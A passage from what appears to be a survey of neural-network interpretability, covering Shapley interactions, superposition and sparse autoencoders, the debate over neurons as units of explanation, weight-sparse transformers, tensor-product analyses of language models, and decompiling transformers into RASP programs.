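The last column shows where the information is lost. A Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so different interactions can add up to the same score.

The interactions within any set of inputs add up exactly to the network's output on that set, relative to the baseline. This alone proves little, because with ten inputs the method replaces 1,024 outputs, one for each subset, with 1,024 interactions. The interactions explain the network only if most of them are close to zero. Ren and colleagues tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each sentence as inputs. They counted an interaction as salient if it was at least 5% as strong as the strongest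 one. On average, about 29 interactions were salient for OPT-1.3B, 30 for Aquila-7B and 51 for LLaMA-7B. They report that a few salient interactions closely reproduce a network's outputs on masked inputs.

The threshold alone would not guarantee this, because a thousand interactions, each with 1% of the largest one's strength, would together be ten times as strong as the largest if they all had the same sign. But the reported strengths fall off roughly exponentially, so most of the omitted interactions are much weaker than that.

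Ren and colleagues also prove that interactions must be sparse under three conditions. The network has no interactions among very large sets of inputs, its average confidence rises as more inputs become visible, and its confidence does not collapse when some are hidden. The third condition is

ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m), for m′ ≤ m

where ū(m) is the average of u over all sets of m inputs. In the language models, p was between about 0.9 and 1.5. At 1.5, hiding half of the visible words leaves at least 35% of the average output. Between 85% and 90% of sentences met the second condition. The others had more salient interactions, about 43 to 80 on average, but still far fewer than 1,024.

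This follows a network's biases only partly. The researcher selects the parts, which are words or regions. The measure of simplicity fits in some cases, such as parity, which needs a great many interactions and is also hard for networks to learn. It fits poorly for "at least one of these ten inputs is present", which has 1,023 equally strong interactions even though a single unit can compute it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this problem with OR and suggest treating such a group as one concept. They also attribute sparsity to the task, which requires sensible answers on partly hidden inputs, rather than to the architecture.

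This method, like others that only query a network, cannot distinguish the clinic's network from its surrogate, because both have interactions of 1 for the form, 1 for the notes and −2 for the two together.

### From a tendency to a particular network

Knowing what networks generally learn does not establish what a particular network has learned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that people design how models learn but do not specify what the models learn.

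In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Newton's law is a short description of all this data, so a general bias toward simplicity might lead the network to learn it. The researchers then trained the network further to predict the strength of the force on each planet and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. On five different samples of solar systems, they got five different laws, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that received the true masses, velocities and relative positions.

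This test shows how the network adapts to a new task, which is only indirect evidence about how it predicted orbits. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the network and found a likely cause. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring positions. After training, its internal map of space was still too distorted to give reliable distances, which any law of gravity requires.

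Liu and colleagues changed the network's biases, first by giving it continuous coordinates and adding noise to its training inputs so that small errors would not build up. With a long history of positions to work from, the network fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. An explanation in terms of forces would therefore be right only for the second network, although both are transformers that predict orbits.

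Inductive biases matter a great deal, but knowing that networks prefer simple functions isn't enough to choose between two simple explanations. A bias is more useful as a source of hypotheses. Cranmer and colleagues used one to hypothesize that the messages might be forces, but they still had to compare the messages with the true forces to find out. With Tan and colleagues' software, researchers can also replace a small network with the formula that describes it and test whether the rest of the model still works.

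Cranmer and colleagues also knew that particles interact in pairs and could build the network accordingly, an advantage that is rare outside physics. Tan and colleagues warn that without such constraints, a network may split one function across several components into pieces that make no sense separately. They fitted formulas to the answers that a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, gave for sums of two three-digit numbers. The candidates included x₀ + x₁, but their selection rule led them to a more complicated formula containing a sine. That formula describes the model's answers, including its errors, but doesn't show which of the model's components do the adding.

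## Neurons, features and circuits as units of explanation

To explain a network in terms of its own parts, researchers have to decide what those parts are. Neurons are the obvious choice because the architecture defines them and anyone with access to the network can record their activity. But from about 2020, many researchers in mechanistic interpretability came to think that neurons were the wrong parts, because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. They turned to features, which are properties that a network represents as directions across many neurons, and to circuits, which are groups of connected parts that together produce one behaviour. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had argued against neurons withdrew the argument, and the field is now divided.

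### Three features in two dimensions

The main argument against neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, but the network needs to represent snow, pianos and passports. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

snow = (1, 0), piano = (−0.5, 0.87), passport = (−0.5, −0.87)

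The layer's activity is the sum of the directions of whatever is present. To read off a feature, the next layer multiplies the activity by that feature's direction and applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with 0:

| Present | Activity | Snow | Piano | Passport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow and piano | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

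A feature that occurs alone is recovered exactly, because its overlaps with the other two are negative and ReLU sets those overlaps to zero. Two features that occur together are recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning each is usually absent. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in about 3 inputs out of 10,000, compared with half of all inputs if each appears 50% of the time.

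Smolensky's exact unbinding avoids this interference because its role vectors are linearly independent. A network in superposition represents more features but loses this exactness.

Neither neuron in the example stands for one thing. The second is positive for pianos and negative for passports. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that this can happen without superposition. The units that carry a + b and a − b are both polysemantic, but a change of coordinates separates their two features. Three features in two dimensions, however, need more directions than there are neurons.

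### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover this longer list. It takes the activity x of one layer, converts it into a much longer list of feature activities f, and then reconstructs x from them:

encoder: f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

decoder: x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty that pushes most feature activities to 0. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and designers usually fix its length at 1 so that training can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking f and enlarging W₂. Afterwards a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate each feature and names it. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of work on sparse coding, and date its use on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024.

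The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. Suppose the autoencoder has found the right three directions, λ is 0.2 and only snow is present. An activity of 1 reconstructs the layer exactly, but the penalty gives a loss of 0.2. An activity of 0.9 gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a total loss of 0.19, so training lowers the activity.

When snow and a piano appear together, setting the snow and piano features to 1 each reconstructs the layer exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. A fourth feature pointing at (0.5, 0.87) does the same with a penalty of λ. If the pair is common enough, training will favour a single feature for "snow with piano", even though the network was built from two separate ones, so a feature in an autoencoder's dictionary is only a hypothesis about the network.

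### Joining parts into circuits

A list of features does not show how a network uses them. Sawant and Krejčí describe circuit research as a cycle in which researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal on the network's behaviour. Their example is the induction head, which helps a language model continue a text such as "I always enjoyed visiting Aunt Sally", followed later by "Aunt". An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text, and this circuit uses two:

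1. An early head copies to each position a record of the word before it, so the position of "Sally" carries the information "preceded by Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", a later head looks for positions that carry this information and finds "Sally".
3. The later head copies "Sally" forward, which raises its score as the next word.

Activation patching tests such an account by intervention. Researchers run the model on the same text with "Mary" in place of "Sally", record the later head's output, and insert it into the original run. If the account is right, the model should now favour "Mary". Suppose its preference for "Mary" over "Sally" is −4 in the original run, +4 in the other run and +2 after patching. The patch has moved the preference by 6 of the 8 points. This shows, as input-output queries could not, that three quarters of the effect passes through the head and the rest through other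 parts of the model.

To build circuits from features, researchers often replace a model's fully connected (MLP) layers with transcoders, relatives of autoencoders that use sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input. In Sawant and Krejčí's example, features for "Michael Jordan" and "sport" combine into a feature for a discussion about basketball.

Barez and colleagues compare circuits in language models with work from the 1990s that extracted finite state automata from recurrent networks. These automata are machines that move between a fixed set of states. Circuit research and rule extraction have similar aims, but circuit researchers test a model's internal steps as well as its answers.

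Sawant and Krejčí add that the whole effort depends on similar networks forming similar circuits, and would otherwise be "practically doomed". That seems too strong, because an accurate circuit for one widely used model would be useful even if researchers had to start again with the next model.

### Where autoencoders fell short

An autoencoder is a surrogate for one layer, and its fidelity has been a problem. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model typically made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits requires autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

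In 2025 researchers compared autoencoders with simpler tools on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear classifiers trained directly on a model's activations did better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, especially on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data, and the team gave autoencoders a lower priority as a result. Wu, Arora and colleagues reached a similar result with their benchmark, AxBench. Subtracting a model's average activity without a concept from its average activity with it gave a better way to detect the concept than autoencoders did. Prompting worked best for making a model write about a concept.

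These comparisons favour the simpler tools in one respect, because a classifier needs labelled examples and a prompt needs someone who knows what to ask for. An autoencoder might still find something nobody thought to look for, but researchers would need more than plausibility to believe the result. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that autoencoders, like several other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Guided Backprop failed the same control in Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks. The 2025 paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment that placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues recommend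 treating each explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a definite alternative to test it against.

### The case for neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, thinks the field adopted autoencoders for a bad reason. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from research Cammarata had contributed to on InceptionV1, an image network from 2014.

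The most famous polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains how Cammarata's team reexamined it. The original researchers had used an algorithm that alters an image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. Because ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur regardless of what the neuron detected. The team kept the altered images closer to real ones and also looked for what suppressed the neuron most. They found that the neuron responded to V shapes, including foxes' faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat, and that round shapes suppressed it.

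In the other classic case, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, apparently so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later part of the network uses that combination. On this account, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, which helps in recognising both dogs and cars.

Many neurons in InceptionV1's last layer still looked incoherent. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers take on too much, and weak tools, which made them look even less coherent. With existing architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Architecture also determined whether the parts were readable in Cranmer and colleagues' graph networks. This result does not by itself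 prove that the original InceptionV1 was free of superposition, so Cammarata also retrained the original design, followed its least readable neurons, and found that they had grown into neighbouring concepts.

Under the superposition hypothesis, small networks should pack unrelated features together when they run out of neurons. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones used broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. 高 describes a more extreme test, in which the team cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten were readable, and one covered curves and rings that had previously taken ten separate detectors. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons alone does not force a network into superposition. The result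 may not extend to rare, specific facts in a language model, because a network can overlap sparse features with the least interference.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its range one related step at a time. In a language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". 高 gives another chain, from rapeseed flowers to broccoli. The weakness of this idea is that a patient observer could find a chain between almost any two things. Researchers can test it by watching a neuron during training to see whether the steps occur in order, and Cammarata says he has seen this happen.

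Recent estimates of neuron interpretability in language models are much higher than earlier ones. In 2023 Anthropic researchers gave the median neuron in a small model a score of 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

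### Testing neurons in a language model

The companion study puts this view to harder tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a component called a router sends each token, a word or part of a word, to a few groups of neurons known as experts. Each neuron computes

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z·σ(z)

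from the incoming activity x and two lists of weights, g and u. It then adds a times a fixed output vector to the model's running state. The first factor works as a gate. If g·x is 2, SiLU gives 1.76, so a is 5.3 when u·x is 3 and −5.3 when u·x is −3. This is why a neuron has two poles.

Tigges and colleagues set out three ways in which neurons could turn out to be useless for explanation and tested each:

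| Possible problem | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning lies in patterns of many weak activations | Set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to 0 | Loss rose by 2.9% |
| Each neuron has many unrelated roles | Trace what drives each firing and what uses it, then group the firings | Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest |
| No short description predicts a neuron's behaviour | Give a language model the description and ask where the neuron fires | 95% accuracy against random text |

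They also replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a language model predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. For instance, if perfect values would have reduced the loss by 0.010, the predicted ones reduced it by 0.0073. This is the most convincing result, because the rest of the network has to be able to use the values predicted from the description. Research agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

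The 95% figure is easier to reach than it sounds. Few random passages mention Colorado, so for a neuron that responds to Colorado, a vague description such as "places in the American West" might score nearly as well as "Colorado". Passages about Utah would better distinguish the two descriptions.

The rise in loss can also be expressed as an equivalent loss of training compute. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, roughly the rate in early studies of language models, a 2.9% rise is equivalent to losing a little over 40% of the compute. That is far less than Bushnaq's estimate for inserting a single autoencoder, but the weak activations evidently contribute to the model's performance.

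Tigges and colleagues also ran their analysis on random directions in the model's activity. This is the right control for the claim that neurons are special, because a short description of a neuron is little evidence for that claim if arbitrary mixtures of neurons can be described equally well. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, with more than one meaning.

### Replies from outside Goodfire

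Goodfire has a financial interest in the answer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that several researchers were unimpressed by the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford, one of the researchers behind AxBench, considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata conceded that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

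A more specific objection came from measurements on 23 open models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai kept the limit of a 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number still rose in every family of dense models, which have no separate experts:

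| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if every part has a clear name. However, these counts cover everything a model needs for its predictions, and a single behaviour may need far fewer parts. According to the same post, the research organisation Transluce showed in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

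The post raises two further doubts about the Goodfire study. First, Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token, and counting its neurons raises the share they kept from about 8% to about 18%. Second, in two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. It is still unknown whether this is true of the model Goodfire tested.

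testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on the texts used. An explanation is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, so the post proposes testing neurons on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests a simple baseline: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

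The strongest outside support comes from Anthropic, where researchers had done much to develop sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's state. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. Someone who examined only these unrelated inputs would call the neuron polysemantic, but it contributes the name "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

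Practical tests gave mixed results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons need no second model or labels, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Similar classifiers had outperformed autoencoders a year earlier.

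### Changing the training instead

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models while forcing nearly all the weights to be exactly 0, in some models about 999 in every 1,000. At that sparsity, a neuron with 2,000 possible inputs keeps about two, so a person can follow its connections by hand. Barez and colleagues class this kind of training as a way to make a model interpretable by design.

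In one task, the model had to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers removed as much of the model as they could without harming its performance on the task, which left a circuit that was easy to follow. One neuron detects any quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, whose sign determines the closing mark. This circuit could do the task on its own, and the full model could not do it once the circuit was removed. Across the researchers' tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

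Weight-sparse models need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A readable circuit in a sparse model also explains only that model. It can provide a good hypothesis about an ordinary model that a company uses, but researchers still have to test the hypothesis by intervening on that model.

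### Distributed and still readable

If superposition is common, a network whose concepts are spread over many neurons could be read in symbols, which researchers had long doubted. Each symbol would be a direction in the network's activations that a suitable dictionary could recover, even though single neurons cannot be read this way. The reading would be approximate, much as Smolensky expected, because overlapping features interfere with one another.

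If Cammarata is right, most neurons represent concepts we can name, and it was reasonable for rule-extraction systems such as ERIC to use filters as conditions. The flaw in these systems would be that they reduce each filter to true or false, when both the sign and the strength of an activation matter. Information can still be distributed across neurons on this view. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. Networks trained with sparse weights can learn simple tasks with very little distribution, though this training has drawbacks.

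The evidence currently favours starting with neurons in modern language models, because they are part of the network and researchers can intervene on them without a surrogate model. But many neurons are active on each token, so the evidence does not yet justify ignoring directions that combine them. Naming a part of the network also does not make it a symbol in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. The neuron that contributes "John" would do so in both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so something else in the network has to represent who loves whom.

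## Recovering symbolic structure and programs from trained networks

Smolensky showed in 1990 that a network could represent who loves whom by binding a vector for each person to a vector for a role. He chose those vectors himself, so it remained unclear whether networks that learn from data form similar representations. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested this in 2026 with a method called DISCOVER. Other researchers have tried to recover whole programs from trained networks.

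### Fitting a tensor product to a network

The simplest test used networks that reverse lists of letters, turning "Q M Z" into "Z M Q". Each network has an encoder, which turns the list into one vector, and a decoder, which turns that vector into the output. All ten copies of the network reversed every list in a test set they had not seen before, so the vector must record both the letters and their order. DISCOVER investigates how it does so in three steps:

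1. The researchers decide what the fillers and roles are. Here the fillers are the letters and the roles are their positions.
2. They train a tensor product model to imitate the encoder's vector E. The model has one vector f for each filler and one vector r for each role, and computes W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b. W and b can stretch, rotate and shift the result.
3. They feed the imitation to the network's own decoder and count how often the whole output is correct.

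The decoder never trained on these imitations, so it can succeed only if they hold the information in a form it already uses.

McCoy and colleagues tried five ways of assigning roles. For the list "Q M Z C", they are:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right to left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
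| Bidirectional (letters before, letters after) | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Wickelroles (the neighbouring letters) | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

With bidirectional roles, the decoder's output was correct at least 99.98% of the time for every copy of the network. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, which makes sense because the last letter has to come out first. Left-to-right roles and the bag of words, which ignores order, did poorly.

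These failures show that a tensor product can't fit just any set of vectors. With left-to-right roles, for example, it forces the vectors for four lists to satisfy

E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z)

and nothing in the design of the original network requires this. The number of adjustable values doesn't explain the success either. For lists of up to six letters there are 729 Wickelroles and only 21 bidirectional roles, but the bidirectional roles always worked better.

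The researchers repeated the test with four architectures and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. Bidirectional roles gave an average accuracy above 99% for 11 of the 12 combinations. The lowest average, 97.3%, was for reversal by a transformer whose decoder could use only one of the encoder's vectors. When the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, the bag of words also worked well.

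### Seven language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector for the full stop, the first point at which the model has processed the whole sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct sentences from these vectors, then gave it tensor product imitations of those vectors instead. They did this for seven models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

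The imitations worked perfectly in every model for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", with the roles of subject, verb and object. For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word order did better than roles based on grammar, so the full stop seems to record mainly word order.

On these harder sentences, the decoder often did better with the imitation than with the real vector. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the decoder reconstructed 96% of sentences from the imitations and 71% from the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model contains a noisy version of a tensor product and that the imitation is a clean version. This is plausible, since the decoder learned only from real vectors and must have picked up the structure from them. But the imitation is built from the sentence's actual words, so it can restore a word that the real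 vector has partly lost. The rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted with MofN were flawed in the same way as explanations of their network, since they were sometimes right where the network was wrong.

Results from a separate decoder also don't show whether the language model itself uses this structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-OSS's own vectors with the imitations, in all 25 layers and for nearly every word of the input, and had the model answer from those. The six tasks included arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code and turning active sentences into passive ones. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and each word's vector had to represent the earlier words as well as the word itself. With these roles, accuracy on every task was within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

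This score counts correct answers rather than answers that match the model's. The difference matters little for arithmetic, where GPT-OSS is nearly always right. But GPT-OSS is right on only 76% of syllogisms, so an imitation could reach the same score while making different mistakes.

### Editing one part of a sentence

If a vector really is a sum of filler-role pairs, researchers should be able to swap one pair for another. Take the grid for "John loves Mary" from the earlier example, subtract Mary as patient and add John as patient:

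top row: 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 and 7 − 6 + 2 = 3

bottom row: 3 − 1 + 2 = 4 and 4 − 2 + 4 = 6

The result is the grid for "John loves John". McCoy and colleagues made such edits to the vectors of GPT-OSS, using the pairs that DISCOVER had fitted, and checked whether the model answered as if its input had been different:

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change a number, such as 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 97.8% |
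| Change which Python function the code calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

The average over all 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%, so some kinds worked less well than most of these examples. Edits that respected sentence structure succeeded far more often than those that respected only word order.

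The edits are the best evidence that the structure is part of the model's computation, because a description that only happened to fit the vectors would not predict what the model does after an edit. Editing a word's vector was usually enough to change that word, but moving a word to a different role also required editing the vectors of later words. The model therefore spreads information about structure more widely than information about individual words.

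### Are the pairs built from shared parts?

A network could pass all these tests with a separate, unrelated vector for every pair, such as one for "C in third place". Fodor and Pylyshyn would not have accepted this as structure. McCoy and colleagues checked for this by leaving some pairs out when they fitted the tensor product. If the network's vectors for pairs are unrelated, DISCOVER can't predict the missing ones and can only match the leftover letters to the empty places at random. With n missing pairs, it would be right 1/n! of the time, or one time in six for three pairs.

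DISCOVER did much better than this in every case except the standard transformer that alternated letters and GPT-OSS doing arithmetic. The vectors for pairs therefore usually have parts in common, as Smolensky proposed.

But the network itself had seen all the pairs during training, so this doesn't show that it would handle a new one. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Linzen in which networks trained on a word such as "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may build systematic vectors only for combinations it has encountered. If so, these networks still don't explain why people are always systematic, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked.

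McCoy and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The experimenter chooses the roles, so a failure may mean only that nobody tried the right ones. Even a success does not identify the roles exactly, because bidirectional roles, for example, can imitate left-to-right roles by ignoring half of their information. DISCOVER also describes the finished vectors but not how the network computes them. The researchers do not claim that any network multiplies fillers by roles, and they compare their work to describing a bird's feather without explaining how it grows.

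### One structure behind four methods

Zhang and McCoy argue that tensor products explain why several popular interpretability methods work. They fitted one to the vectors of small networks that copy or reverse six numbers, and of six larger models given sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". They then used the fitted vectors to reproduce the results of four methods:

- **Analogies.** Researchers have long known that adding and subtracting word vectors can complete analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". For number lists, E(2 1 7) − E(3 1 0) + E(3 5 0) should equal E(2 5 7), because every other filler-role pair cancels. Analogies computed from the fitted vectors were at least as accurate as those computed from the network's own.
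- **Linear classifiers.** A classifier that reads the subject from a sentence's vector does the same job as unbinding. Classifiers built from the fitted vectors largely matched trained ones, and did badly at the same positions.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** An autoencoder with one feature for each filler-role pair captured 96% of the variation in the vectors on average, somewhat less than most trained autoencoders.
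- **Activation patching.** Zhang and McCoy calculated the change that would replace one subject with another, without running the model on the second sentence. In all three language models they tested, the effects correlated almost perfectly with those of ordinary patching (0.9998 or higher).

These four methods detect the same thing, but they are not four independent confirmations of tensor products. All four add vectors or read them with weighted sums, so they would also work if the network had an unrelated vector for each pair. The sentences use 77 occupations as subjects or objects and five verbs, so 159 such vectors would be enough. Only a test with missing pairs can rule this out. Zhang and McCoy ran a small one, and the fitted model generalised to the missing pairs.

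The fit was also looser for language models. It captured over 90% of the variation in models designed to represent sentences, but the reported figure for language models is only "over 60%". Much of a language model's vector may therefore be unrelated to these three roles.

### A programming language for transformers

To describe what a network does with a list, rather than how it represents one, researchers need something like a program. Ordinary programming languages are a poor match for transformers. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a language whose basic operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One selects which positions to read from, another combines the information there, and a third processes each position separately.

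Tracr, a compiler published in 2023, turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer, much as CILP turned logic programs into networks in the 1990s. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how researchers use such programs to test whether interpretability methods are faithful, since the correct explanation of the resulting network is known. Also in 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained "transformer programs", which are transformers restricted during training to weights that convert into readable code. Both approaches explain only networks designed for the purpose.

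Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They first translate all the weights into a variant of RASP. If they can replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales a network's activity, with a simpler operation, this translation is exact. It is also far too long to read. For a transformer with four layers that finds the most frequent letter in a string, the program had 16,201,616 lines. They then remove every part that hardly affects the network's answers, and replace complicated tables of weights with simple operations where possible. Three lines remained:

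1. Count how often each letter occurs, as a share of the string.
2. Use these shares as the scores for the possible answers.
3. Output the letter with the highest score.

For "a b a c a", the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the answer is "a". A one-layer network yielded an equally short program.

For copying a string without repeated letters, the method automatically recovered the induction head described earlier. The program covers strings of all lengths, while a circuit diagram would need connections to every position and would apply to only one length.

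Huang and colleagues counted a program as successful if it gave the same answer as the network, at every position that mattered, on at least 90% of inputs. The results depended on whether the network still worked on strings longer than those it had trained on:

| Tasks | Network handles longer inputs | Programs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 yes, 3 no | 8 of 8, and 0 of 3 |
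| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 yes, 3 no | 9 of 14, and 0 of 3 |

They attribute the failures on networks that can't handle longer inputs to the networks themselves, which probably rely on complicated heuristics that no short program describes. This fits the results, but the method also failed on five networks that do handle longer inputs, so the method can also be at fault. It recovered programs for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 levels deep but not 3, because the simpler replacement for layer normalisation did not work there.

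These programs are more likely to be faithful to the network than TREPAN's trees or Frosst and Hinton's, because the researchers obtained them by cutting down the network's own computation. Each remaining line corresponds to a path through the network. Huang and colleagues think a language model may contain short programs for particular tasks, but they do not expect the whole model to reduce to a simple program.

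### Python programs for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used programs to describe individual attention heads in language models. For each word, a head assigns weights to the words it can draw information from. The researchers recorded these weights on simple children's stories, showed Claude Sonnet 4 a summary, and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the weights from the text alone. After one round of corrections, they had 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, at a cost of about $150.

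They scored each program by intersection over union, adding up the smaller of the real and predicted weights at each position and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives three words weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0, the score is 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54.

In 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, a program written for another head scored higher than the one written for that head. Switching to the best program raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.61 for GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 for TinyLlama, according to the paper's appendix. The main text gives higher averages of 0.69 and 0.74. This suggests that the library works partly because it is large and many heads behave alike, and not because the language model correctly analysed each head.

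Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads' attention weights with the programs' predictions, starting with the best-fitting programs. They could replace 30 to 40% of the heads without significantly reducing accuracy on six question-answering tests, and concluded that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do.

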